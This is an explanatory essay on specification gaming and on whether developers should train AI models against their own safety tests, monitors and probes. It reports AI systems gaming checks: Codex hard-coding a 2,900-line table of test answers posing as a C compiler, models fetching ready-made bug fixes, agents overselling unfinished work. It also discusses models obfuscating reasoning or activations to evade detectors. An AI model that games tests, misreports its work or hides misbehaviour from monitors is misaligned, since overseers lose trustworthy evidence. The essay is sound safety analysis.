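# When training produces its own safety evidence: specification gaming of the checks, and what independent evidence would require

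## Specification gaming and the evidence that it has been fixed

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets an objective's literal terms without achieving what its designer intended. It occurs wherever people train AI systems to raise a numerical score. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, drew on a collection of around 60 cases. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward without stacking the blocks by flipping the red one over so that its bottom face was on top.

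A developer who notices specification gaming will try to fix it and then look for evidence that the fix worked. The evidence might be a test that the model now passes, or a monitor (a system that reads a model's output, reasoning or internal activity and scores it for misbehaviour) that no longer raises alarms. If the developer also uses these results to decide how to train the model or which version to keep, the results can improve while the misbehaviour continues. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how developers should guard against it.

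### Gaming a reward in practice

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. The developer's intentions affect this process only through the reward, so the algorithm cannot account for anything the reward leaves out.

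Researchers usually call specification gaming "reward hacking" when it happens in reinforcement learning. For models that write software, the reward often comes from tests, which are small programs that run the model's code and report pass or fail. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, describes the team's own automated pipeline. It takes a bug fix from a real project on the code-hosting site GitHub, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, restores the project to its broken state and asks the model to repair it. If the tests pass, the model earns the reward. The pipeline accepts a set of tests only if they fail on the broken project and pass on the repaired one, but the tests still check only the final state of the code. They cannot distinguish a model that worked out the bug from one that found the original fix online. In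 the team's logs, 4.3 per cent of attempts retrieved a ready-made solution, and these passed more often than attempts overall (72 per cent against 60 per cent).

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *SpecBench*. They had coding agents build 30 pieces of software from written specifications. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which exercised each feature separately. They never saw a second, held-out set, which tested the same features in combination. One task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates source code in the C language into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's Codex agent fed the visible test programs to a compiler already installed on the machine and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and produced the stored answer. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the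 held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler, 7,900 lines long, that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. AIDE, the search program running Codex, generates a series of candidates and favours whichever scores highest on the visible tests, so it chose the table over the compiler.

No weights changed in this experiment, and AIDE has no motives. Zhao and colleagues call the table a deliberate exploit, and perhaps it was, but it reached the developer because of a comparison between two numbers. Reinforcement learning makes such comparisons repeatedly and updates the weights based on the results. A model can therefore end up gaming its tests without anything we would call intention, simply because the gaming variants scored higher and training kept them.

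The more common failures in *SpecBench* look less like cheating. On a database task, the code passed 100 per cent of the visible tests but 35 per cent of the held-out ones, because the agent had written a separate routine for each feature and the routines could not share information. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges and spreads, would roughly support calling this bad engineering rather than gaming. It does not treat failing hidden tests as proof of hacking, and counts a solution as a hack only if it copies values out of the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. That distinction is fair if one wants to know what the model is disposed to do, but in both cases a developer who sees only the 100 per cent will wrongly conclude that the code works.

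### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is known in economics as Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes that the better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is Strathern's. In machine learning, the measure is usually a proxy for something that nobody can measure directly.

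Several different mechanisms go under this name. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form and the hardest to avoid. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Picking the candidates with the highest proxy scores then also selects for lucky noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate that scores ten points above average on the proxy is, on average, about five points better on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The recruits will probably be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests.

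In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The lookup table is an example. Among programs that people write when they are trying to write a compiler, those that pass more tests tend to be better compilers. None of those programs is a lookup table, so studying them would not have helped anyone anticipate one.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy, or on a common cause of the proxy and the goal, and so breaks the link between the two. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. The training weakens the correlation between scores on two different tests, so a good score on one becomes a poorer guide to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests a similar case for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned scorer may come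 to reward length, and the model will then write longer answers that are no better.

The remaining mechanism is adversarial Goodhart, where an agent with its own goals anticipates the measure and works around it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded this case in 2022 because the models it studied were too weak to attempt it, and warned that its results might not hold once models could. Selection alone produces the first two mechanisms, regressional and extremal Goodhart, even if the model does not know that a measure exists.

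How much damage to expect from optimising a proxy depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the proxy further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, with long tails (very large errors that are not very rare) favouring harm. Developers do not know the shape of that tail. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers therefore cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that there should be a limit on how far anyone optimises general-purpose AI. Even if one doubts that conclusion, the narrower point matters for safety testing, because a developer cannot infer from a check's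 good record how much more training pressure it will withstand.

### The same problem one level up

Suppose the developer of the C compiler spots the lookup table and adds a program that scans the model's code for stored test outputs and subtracts from the reward when it finds any. Training now optimizes the model to do well on both the tests, which stand in for "this compiles C programs", and the scan, which stands in for "this did not game the tests".

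A genuine compiler satisfies both measures, but so do two other kinds of program. One scatters the stored answers through thousands of lines of plausible-looking code, in a form the scanner does not recognise. The other handles only the kinds of statement that occur in the test programs. The scanner flags none of the three, so the developer can truthfully report that detected gaming has fallen to zero.

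The Qwen Team did something close to this in real training. It added a monitor that searches the full record of each attempt for a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix, and cuts the reward when it finds one. Averaged over three coding benchmarks, the hack rate was 37.76 per cent without the monitor in training and 1.31 per cent with it. But the team defines the hack rate as the share of attempts that the same monitor flags, so the rate would fall whether the model had stopped hacking or had switched to shortcuts missing from the list. The team's other headline figure, a rise in clean solutions from 40 to 61 per cent, has the same weakness, since "clean" means passing the tests without being flagged by the monitor.

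Added together, the team's figures show that the overall pass rate fell from about 69 to about 61 per cent. The model may have given up its shortcuts and replaced most of the lost passes with honest work, or it may have found new, undetected shortcuts that work slightly less often than the old ones. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looked through fresh attempts for new tricks, and recurring ones went onto the list. This precaution makes a wholesale move to undetected shortcuts less likely, because the developer would have had to miss them repeatedly. The evidence still lacks a separate measure of the target that is not merely a transformation of the proxy. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, ask for such a measure before anyone can say whether a proxy and its target have diverged.

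### What a passed check is worth

Safety evidence is any result that someone offers as a reason to believe a model is safe. How good a reason it is depends on a comparison that is easy to forget. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, who write about certifying engineered systems in general, insist that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation. It is not enough that safe models pass a test; unsafe ones have to pass it less often. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability that a safe model passes, divided by the probability that an unsafe model passes. (I. J. Good, whose work on the subject goes back to wartime codebreaking with Turing, used its logarithm as his measure of the weight of evidence.) Bayes' rule in its odds form then gives the effect of a pass:

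odds of safe to unsafe after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

The odds before the test come from the base rate, which is the share of models from a given training method that are safe. If the ratio is 1, a pass doesn't change these odds, so it provides no evidence that the model is safe.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents hard programming problems with easy opportunities to cheat, and held back some of the tests. Its percentages for the unambiguous problems imply that 70 solutions by Anthropic's Claude Code agent passed every visible test, of which 63 were legitimate attempts and 7 were not. Of these, 61 of the legitimate solutions and 3 of the others also passed the held-out tests. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 2.3, and a pass raised the odds that a solution was legitimate from 9 to 1 to about 20 to 1. That is some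 help, but less than one might expect. The three illegitimate solutions that passed used partial methods that happened to work on the test cases. Seven is a tiny sample, and two more passes among the seven would have lowered the ratio to about 1.4. Gabor and colleagues also had to assume that nearly all the solutions their detectors did not flag were legitimate, so the true ratio may be lower.

Nobody in that experiment trained the agent against the held-out tests. Doing so could raise the denominator of the ratio, which is the share of unsafe models that pass. In a made-up example, 95 per cent of safe models pass a check and 10 per cent of unsafe ones do, giving a ratio of 9.5. If the odds were even beforehand, a pass makes it about 90 per cent likely that the model is safe. If training then raises the pass rate of unsafe models to 80 per cent, the ratio drops to about 1.2 and a pass makes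 it only 54 per cent likely that the model is safe, even though the test report looks the same.

Training on the check may also make a larger share of models safe, as the developer hoped, so that any given model is more likely to be safe even before its test result is known. Whether a rise in this base rate from, say, 10 to 50 per cent is worth a weaker test depends on how much worse the test becomes at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones.

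Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which the ratio falls to 1. Engineers want to show that their test oracle, which judges whether each test gave the correct result, is sound. Their evidence is that they validated it extensively on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed slightly since then. If the engineers don't know how those changes affect the oracle, Bloomfield and Rushby consider the evidence worthless. A monitor that developers validated before training a model against it is in a similar position, because its accuracy was measured on the model as it was before that training.

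### How evidence becomes tied to training

Putting a check into the reward is the most obvious way to compromise it. There are at least four routes.

1. The check is part of the reward. The Qwen Team's monitor is an example, since the model earns less whenever the monitor finds a pattern on its list.
2. Training on something else alters what the check reads. Manheim and Garrabrant's teacher need never have shown the pupils the second test for the coaching to change what its scores mean.
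3. The developer keeps changing the model until it passes. The check never touches the weights directly, but the developer keeps the versions that do well on it, much as AIDE kept the lookup table.
4. The judge that produces the evidence shares an origin with the model. The Qwen Team, for instance, had one of its own Qwen models label more than 500,000 rounds of conversation with users as training data, and a judge from the same family may share the blind spots of the model it helps to train.

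### Where the views part

Little of the arithmetic is disputed, but even people who accept all of it give developers opposite advice because they expect different input values.

They differ first on what a model learns when a developer trains it against a check. It might learn to behave well, or it might learn obfuscation, which removes the signs of misbehaviour but not the misbehaviour. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detecting reward hacking in generated code, describes the danger as a feedback loop in which optimisation changes the behaviour that the monitor must detect. Experiments have produced both outcomes, sometimes in the same study. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong and Engels, 2026) reports that models evaded accurate monitors, but also that some designs reduced hacking. If good behaviour is the usual result, training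 on checks raises the base rate of good behaviour and lowers the checks' likelihood ratio only slightly. If obfuscation is the usual result, the main effect of training is to make the checks less informative.

A second disagreement is about checks that are never used in training. Reserving a test is worthwhile only if it stays informative as the model changes, and both the coaching effect and the developer's habit of testing and fixing give reasons to doubt that it will. How fast the test decays matters a great deal, because a test that loses a tenth of its value over a training run is still a good test.

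Two checks that each miss one unsafe model in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, a point that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes about redundant components generally. If both checks miss the same models, the pair still misses one in ten and the second check adds nothing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies related reasoning to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It argues that a second piece of evidence adds more weight the more it differs from the first. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, looks different from a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, but whether the two still fail on different models after the same training run has to be measured.

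## The case for keeping safety tests out of training

If training on a check can make a pass worthless as evidence, an obvious precaution is to keep some checks out of training. Several writers on AI safety think developers should do this as a rule. They disagree about which checks the rule covers, and their reasons differ enough that an experiment could undermine one argument for the rule without affecting another.

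### Two ways to quiet a detector

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known short version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. Item 27 is about a developer who has a detector for "unaligned thoughts", meaning thoughts that serve goals the developer did not intend, and who trains the model until the detector stops flagging them. The model can reach that point by having fewer such thoughts or by having them in a form the detector misses. Training rewards both changes, so the developer is, in Yudkowsky's words, "partially optimizing for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect".

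With the word "partially", Yudkowsky grants that some of the pressure produces better thoughts, though he doesn't estimate how much. Elsewhere on his list, he argues that developers have no general method for giving a model a particular inner property or verifying that it has one. He also argues that a model which understands its situation can choose its outputs to mislead people, so observing its behaviour cannot settle questions about anything it might be hiding. If both claims are right, a detector of thoughts is close to the only tool that could expose a deceptive model, and training against it makes it less reliable. That damage matters less to someone who expects other tools to keep working.

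In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, proposed a rule against some kinds of training, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes. A model produces an output X by some method M, and a developer can analyse M with a technique T. The developer may train on X, but never on M or T. In a language model, the most readable part of M is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability techniques, which are methods for reading a model's inner workings, "the Most Forbidden Technique", because T is how the developer finds out that the model is misbehaving. He predicts that a developer who trains on T will rapidly lose the ability to see what the model is doing in the cases where it matters most. He is predicting much more than a partial loss, and experiments could show him to be wrong.

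### What has to stay in reserve

Mowshowitz's line between outputs and everything else can look arbitrary, since a score for outputs is also a proxy. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, made this objection in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), saying he saw no fundamental reason why developers should feel free to train on behaviour but not on internals. The researcher Bronson Schoen replied under the post that the important idea is "having a held out detector", one whose results have not influenced training.

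Schoen's argument relies on the order of causes inside a model. Internal activations produce the chain of thought, which shapes the output. A developer who trains on outputs can, at least in theory, still check the chain of thought, and then the activations, for misbehaviour that the outputs no longer show. If the developer trains directly on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, there is nothing earlier in the sequence to check. Schoen thinks the obvious possibility then is that the model has obfuscated activations. On his account, training on outputs is safer because they come last in the sequence, rather than because they are harder to game.

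Nanda answered that the argument depended heavily on what counts as a "held out detector", because activations can be read in many ways. If training defeats a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, a non-linear probe might still work, and so might a probe for some other concept. A developer could then train on one reading of the activations and keep another out of training. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026) sets roughly the same limit and credits the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo with the best statement of it: developers may train on any proxy as long as measures uncorrelated with it remain available for validation. This rule permits much more than Mowshowitz does, but developers must know which measures are uncorrelated, and the post acknowledges that this is not straightforward to measure.

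Schoen also complained about the burden of proof. He expects companies to adopt any technique that helps with capabilities or deployment unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and he calls this standard "completely unreasonable". His main example is training on the chain of thought. He says Anthropic did this at first, and OpenAI had to write a paper to argue that it leads to obfuscation.

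Nanda thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, but he doubted that interpretability was good enough yet to be worth protecting, since there was no lie detector he trusted. This is a real difficulty for keeping tests out of training, because a reserved test with a likelihood ratio near 1 provides almost no evidence, however carefully the developer guards it. But such a test would not be much of a training signal either, so his doubt is a weak reason to start training on it.

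### Wentworth's objection to training on outputs

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks even outputs are the wrong thing to train on. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he notes that engineers usually succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He thinks humanity will probably survive advanced AI if that process works, so he looks for ways it could fail. One way is for developers to remove the signs that something has gone wrong.

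His analogy is a software executive who pays programmers for every change that reduces the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers respond by making the software fail without reporting errors. Customers have as many problems as before, and probably more over time, because unreported faults don't get fixed.

Wentworth sees the same scheme in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model according to people's ratings of what it did. The ratings help fix some faults, but they also favour those that people systematically overlook. He cites a network that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hold the hand in front of it, which looked like a grasp to the human observer. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it is the only alignment strategy he knows of that makes problems less visible.

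Wentworth considers whether his argument proves too much, since companies have always had incentives like the executive's. He replies that large organisations do hide problems at every level, often until a disaster reveals them, and that people survived this only because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology.

A commenter also objected that Wentworth sorts possible futures into those where iteration works and those where it fails, which leaves no room for a technique that fixes some problems, hides others and does more good than harm overall. Wentworth answered that companies will train away visible faults whether or not alignment researchers help them, so research on RLHF adds nothing even in futures where iteration works. He also put the probability that iteration fails for human-level AI close to 1. His answer explains his choice of research topic, but not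 how many faults RLHF hides for each one it fixes. The commenter's objection depends on that number, and a developer would need to know it.

### MacDermott's calculation

In March 2025 Matt MacDermott quantified the difference between training a model on a test and using the test to select models. He proposed that a developer who detects misalignment discard the model and train another. He was responding to people who see only two options, pausing AI development, which they consider implausible, and training against the detector, which they consider hopeless.

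In his example, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also sets out, a developer has a list of training ideas. An idea picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of producing an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developer intended. The developer also has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent because a tiny change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails will make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

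Suppose the developer runs the test only at the end of training, discards any model that fails, and tries another idea from the list. Out of 1,000 training runs, 100 would produce aligned models, and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 would produce misaligned models, and 90 of those would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

Trying repeatedly does not change this. Each attempt has a 9 per cent chance of producing an aligned model that passes, a 9 per cent chance of producing a misaligned model that passes, and an 82 per cent chance of a failure, after which the developer starts again. The probability that the process ends with an aligned model is

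0.09 × (1 + 0.82 + 0.82² + …) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5

This argument does not depend on how models learn, because the developer draws from the same pool of models every time and uses the test only to choose which one to keep.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the loss, the number that training reduces. Bayes' rule still holds, but the old pass rates describe models trained without the penalty, and the set-up does not supply new ones. Finding them requires predicting how gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, will lower the new loss. MacDermott guesses that it will make the tiny change that turns a fail into a pass and leave the misalignment in place. He admits that this is "not quite a mathematical question", because nobody can be sure how the penalty alters the course of training.

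| What the developer does with the test (1,000 runs) | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves it for the end and discards failures | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Puts it in the loss, if MacDermott's guess is right | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Without the penalty, 810 of the 1,000 models would be misaligned and fail the test. Suppose the guess is wrong, and the penalty makes some of these models aligned and only disguises the rest. Training on the test would then match holding it back once the penalty had made 400 of the 810, or about half, aligned. It would also produce a usable candidate from every run, whereas the held-back test would reject 82 per cent of them. So for a test like this one, much depends on how many models Yudkowsky's "partially" takes to be aligned and how many only disguised.

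MacDermott builds the intuition with a sillier example. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and both test people by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds". Alice stops people in the street, and the first person to translate it correctly does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the question and the prize, and the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT. Alice and Bob set the same test, but Bob's poster gives people who don't speak French a reason and a chance to prepare for it.

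### Testing the assumptions

The 10 per cent figure depends on the test being trivial to circumvent. If fooling the test took a large and awkward change to the weights, the easiest way to pass might be to become aligned, and the penalty could do what the developer hoped. MacDermott stipulates that a small change is enough to fool the test, and offers no measurements from any real safety test. *When Is It Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy*, a formal reply, argues that even a small distance does not settle the outcome, because the rest of the loss may already push the model towards passing or failing.

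Holding a test this fragile out of training would also be risky. If a tiny change in the weights can turn a fail into a pass, training for some other purpose could make that change by accident. MacDermott's example rules this out by fixing the pass rates for every model the list produces.

His 50 per cent figure has its own weakness, because it assumes that each training idea succeeds or fails independently of the others. One commenter expected the ideas to succeed or fail together, since alignment may be easy enough that many of them work or so hard that basically none do. *When Is It Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy* gives some reasons to agree. The same community, and maybe the same people, came up with all the ideas, and two training runs may differ only in a few settings. Each failure should therefore lower the developer's estimate of the base rate.

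An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose MacDermott's test is unchanged, but there is a 10 per cent chance that every idea on the list works and a 90 per cent chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If one model fails and the next passes, the chance is 10 per cent, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1 per cent. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass whether or not any idea works. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the model that finally passes has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the same as MacDermott expects from putting the test in the loss.

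The truth presumably lies between this case and full independence. Someone replying to the commenter agreed that resampling only matters if some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy. Either way, a pass on a reserved test means little unless the developer also reports how many earlier models failed it.

In MacDermott's example, the developer also learns nothing from the failures. MacDermott acknowledges that in ordinary machine learning people use earlier validation scores to choose what to try next, and push for the highest score they can get instead of accepting any pass. They can overfit to the validation data this way, though he says that in practice this is far less of a problem than with gradient descent. *When Is It Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy* recommends using the failures to decide which ideas to drop, arguing that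 this works better than blind resampling. That seems right as a way of getting better models, but it also lets information about the test influence the design of the next model, so the 50 per cent no longer follows from the arithmetic alone.

Retraining after a failed test is also expensive. The same reply gives a hypothetical price of $10 billion per training run and expresses doubt that an organisation would discard more than several runs. With MacDermott's figures, getting a pass takes between five and six runs on average, or more than $50 billion at that price. A developer who can afford only one run has an 82 per cent chance of getting a model that fails the reserved test, and the test is then useful only if the developer is willing not to deploy that model.

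MacDermott accepts that the inputs could be much worse than those in his example. If only 1 per cent of models are aligned and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2 per cent chance. He suggests that several decent detectors could together match one very good one if they were independent. If each had a likelihood ratio of 2, a model would have to pass seven of them before its chance of being aligned rose above one half. For someone who thinks these numbers are realistic, holding the test back is still better than training on it, but neither comes close to justifying deployment.

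### What the rule costs

Suppose a probe kept out of training shows that a finished model is concealing something from its users. The developer's quickest response would be to add the probe's score to the training reward. If the probe then no longer detects concealment, that is poor evidence that the concealment has stopped.

The developer could instead discard the model and start again, or go back to an earlier saved version and train differently from there. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that the next attempt's chance of success depends on how far back the developer goes and how much the failed evaluation reveals about the cause. A probe that detects only that something is wrong gives the developer little help in finding the cause. In Yudkowsky's more pessimistic view, someone who knows that a moderately capable system is planning to kill people still doesn't know how to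 build a more capable one that isn't.

Wentworth would want the developer to fix the root cause. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes his long-term proposal as understanding a model's internal concepts well enough to write the intended goal directly into it, without training on any proxy. The post calls this intractable and suggests that a model that kept learning after the edit would probably distort the goal.

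A developer can also train on the reserved probe and stop counting it as evidence. The developer then needs another detector that would catch the same concealment and that the training has not compromised. Without one, the developer can use the probe either to try to remove the fault or to check whether the fault is gone, but not both.

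## The case for building safety measures into training

A developer who keeps a probe out of training gives up whatever the model could have learned from it. Some researchers think this loss is often too great. They defend training on safety measures because they think a better model can make up for a weaker test, and because some training processes have properties that give people a reason to trust the resulting model. If either argument is right, evidence from inside the training loop (everything that changes the model in response to scores) can still have some value.

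### Every training signal is a proxy

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda points out that developers can train only on proxies. He therefore sees the objection to training with model internals as an "isolated demand for rigor", a standard that people apply to one technique but not to others. He thinks the question is which proxies developers should train on, and that only experiments can answer it.

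Current practice supports his premise. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* finds a proxy in each of the main methods of alignment training. RLHF uses people's ratings. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers using written principles, then trains on another model's ratings of how helpful, honest and harmless its answers are. Even imitating good answers relies on someone's judgement that they are good.

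The post describes today's models as mostly well aligned and takes this as a sign that training on proxies has worked so far. It notes exceptions, including models that oversell unfinished work, play down problems and cheat on tasks. These exceptions are a problem for the argument because overselling makes an answer look better to raters, so it is the kind of fault Wentworth would expect training on ratings to leave behind.

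Nanda wants model internals to be considered as a possible training signal because some goals are hard to express in terms of behaviour. For example, a developer might want a model to do something for the right reasons, not just because it knows someone is watching. If two models give the same answer for different reasons, scoring the answer can't distinguish them, but reading their activations might.

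He also thinks that how robust the probe must be depends on whether the model has an honest way to do well, because gradient descent generally finds whatever is easiest to learn. If the model can do well only by defeating the probe, the probe has to be very robust. If there is also an honest way, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the honest way is to learn. For example, when a coding task has a real solution that is slightly harder to find than a hard-coded one, even a mediocre probe for cheating could steer training towards the real solution. But if a mistake in the tests means that no honest program can pass, training will keep rewarding any form of cheating that the probe misses.

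### Frozen and retrained probes

The effect of a probe also depends on how the developer applies it. If the developer adds the probe's reading to the loss, gradient descent works backwards through the probe and finds which changes to the activations would lower that reading. The developer can instead put the probe's score into the reward in reinforcement learning, where the algorithm gets only a score for each attempt. Nanda worries less about the reward version, although he doesn't know how much harder it makes the probe to defeat. A commenter expected the reward version to be worse, reasoning that gradients through one probe would probably defeat only that probe, whereas reinforcement learning would teach the model something that also worked against others.

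Nanda is more worried about probes that the developer regularly retrains, say every 100 steps, than about a frozen probe, which stays fixed throughout training. A probe responds to a pattern in the activations. Training against a frozen probe for deception can shift the pattern until the probe stops responding, while the information remains in another form. Nanda thinks the developer could then probably find it by training a new probe on the finished model. Regular retraining stops the model from evading detection this way during the run, because each new probe is trained on the pattern's current form. The model then either stops being deceptive or ends up with activations that are hard for any such probe to read. Nanda suspects that retraining would make the technique more effective and would also break a range of other interpretability tools.

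Another commenter questioned the distinction, asking why a developer who accepts the gamble once, and finds that a fresh probe can still read the model afterwards, should refuse the same gamble a second time. Nanda answered that repeating it puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable". This seems right, since different probes have little in common except that each can read the model. But he was stating an expectation, and he says he doesn't know whether a new probe would work on a model that had trained against a frozen one.

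That leaves open who should have to prove what, which was Schoen's complaint. Nanda replies that critics of a technique would have to show more than obfuscation. They would also have to show either that the technique doesn't achieve its purpose and has only broken the developer's tests, or that the interpretability tools it breaks were useful. He says critics of training on the chain of thought had an easier case to make, because the chain of thought is readable and clearly useful.

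Nanda is defending research, though, and Schoen is worried about what companies will do with the results, so they could both be right. Nanda thinks frontier developers won't use internals in training unless the gains are large, because it would be a "massive pain" in their training systems. One commenter thought the changes would take a few days at most. If so, the burden of proof is a more urgent question than Nanda suggests.

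### When a better model outweighs a weaker test

MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, compared a test that the developer saves for the end with the same test in the loss. The formal reply to him puts both uses into a single formula, by writing the training method into Bayes' rule:

odds of aligned to misaligned after a pass = [P(pass | aligned, training) / P(pass | misaligned, training)] × odds before the test, given the training

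A change in the training method can alter both the likelihood ratio and the odds before the test, or base odds. To show that method 1 gives more trustworthy models than method 2, one therefore has to show that

(likelihood ratio₁ × base odds₁) / (likelihood ratio₂ × base odds₂) > 1

Training on a test can make the test less informative and still make a model that passes more likely to be safe, because the base odds of safety may rise by a larger factor than the likelihood ratio falls.

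In MacDermott's figures, the base odds are 1 to 9 and a reserved test has a likelihood ratio of 9, so a model that passes has even odds, as he found. On average, it takes about 5.6 runs to get a model that passes.

If the developer trains on the test until every model passes, the likelihood ratio falls to 1. Training on the test is then the better choice only if it raises the base rate from 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent. If the ratio stays above 1, a smaller rise is enough.

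| Likelihood ratio after training on the test | Base rate needed to match the reserved test |
|---|---|
| 9 (undamaged) | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 1 (a pass means nothing) | 50% |
| 0.5 (misaligned models pass more often) | 67% |

The reply suggests how the last row could come about. Suppose a developer rewards models for confessing to few mistakes. A mostly aligned model that still makes small mistakes will confess to them and lose reward, while a misaligned one can keep its reward by never confessing. If the developer then discards the models that fail, it will discard the mostly aligned ones first.

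These thresholds also assume that the developer can keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose instead that the developer can do only a fixed number of runs and will deploy the last model if none passes. On MacDermott's figures, reserving the test then leads to an aligned model 10 per cent of the time with one run, 17 per cent with two and 32 per cent with five. Training on the test would have to beat these rates. A developer that has only one run and will deploy the result regardless therefore has a reason to train on the test if doing so raises the chance of an aligned model above 10 per cent by any amount.

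Keeping the test out of training is better for a developer who would rather deploy nothing than deploy a model that failed. With one run and a reserved test, this developer has a 9 per cent chance of deploying a misaligned model. If the developer instead trained on the test until a pass meant nothing, that chance would be 50 per cent, even if the training raised the share of models that are aligned to one half. On these figures, training on the test is the better choice mainly for developers who have already decided to deploy something.

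### How training on a test could improve the model

Going from 10 per cent aligned to more than 50 is a big improvement, and the formula doesn't show what would produce it. The formal reply's best answer is that training on a test may work better early. A weak model may be unable to fake its way through a test that a more capable one could fake easily. Values may also become harder to change as training goes on, so early pressure to pass might change what the model values, whereas later pressure might only teach it to pretend. A developer could therefore train on a test early, while honesty is still the easiest way to pass, and try to keep the model honest as it becomes more capable.

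The reply illustrates this with a deliberately poor test, the question "are you aligned?". The developer keeps training new weak models until one answers yes. That model then goes through a curriculum designed so that honest models become more intelligent easily and dishonest ones only with difficulty, and the developer penalises any "no" throughout. By the end, the model will almost certainly say yes whatever its goals are, so its final answer is worthless as evidence. It may still be more likely to be aligned than a model whose developer never asked. The example shows that this is possible, but the benefit comes mostly from the curriculum, and the reply doesn't explain how to build one.

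The effect of penalising models for failing a safety test also depends on the rest of the training loss. If misaligned models that fail the test have an ordinary training loss ten units lower than misaligned models that pass it, a one-unit penalty for failing might change very little. If their ordinary losses are equal, the same penalty could result in misaligned models that pass the test wherever training would otherwise have produced ones that fail. A developer would need to know this difference in loss throughout training, because the penalty could help early on and do harm later.

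### Teaching instead of penalising

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes a different response to detected misbehaviour. The developer asks the judge model that caught it to describe what went wrong at several levels of generality. For a program that returns stored answers, the descriptions might be "copied the expected outputs of the tests", "made the tests pass without doing the task" and "presented work as finished when it was not". The developer then extracts principles from these descriptions that would rule out the whole class of misbehaviour, including versions that are harder to catch, and teaches them to the model being trained.

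The teaching could use Constitutional AI or deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method. In deliberative alignment, the developer tells a copy of the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and then trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the instruction. According to the post, such teaching should cause less obfuscation than a penalty. A penalty for stored answers applies only when the detector finds them, so a model can avoid it by hiding its table of answers better. A model that learns to produce worked examples of honest programming gets no special advantage from hiding a table well.

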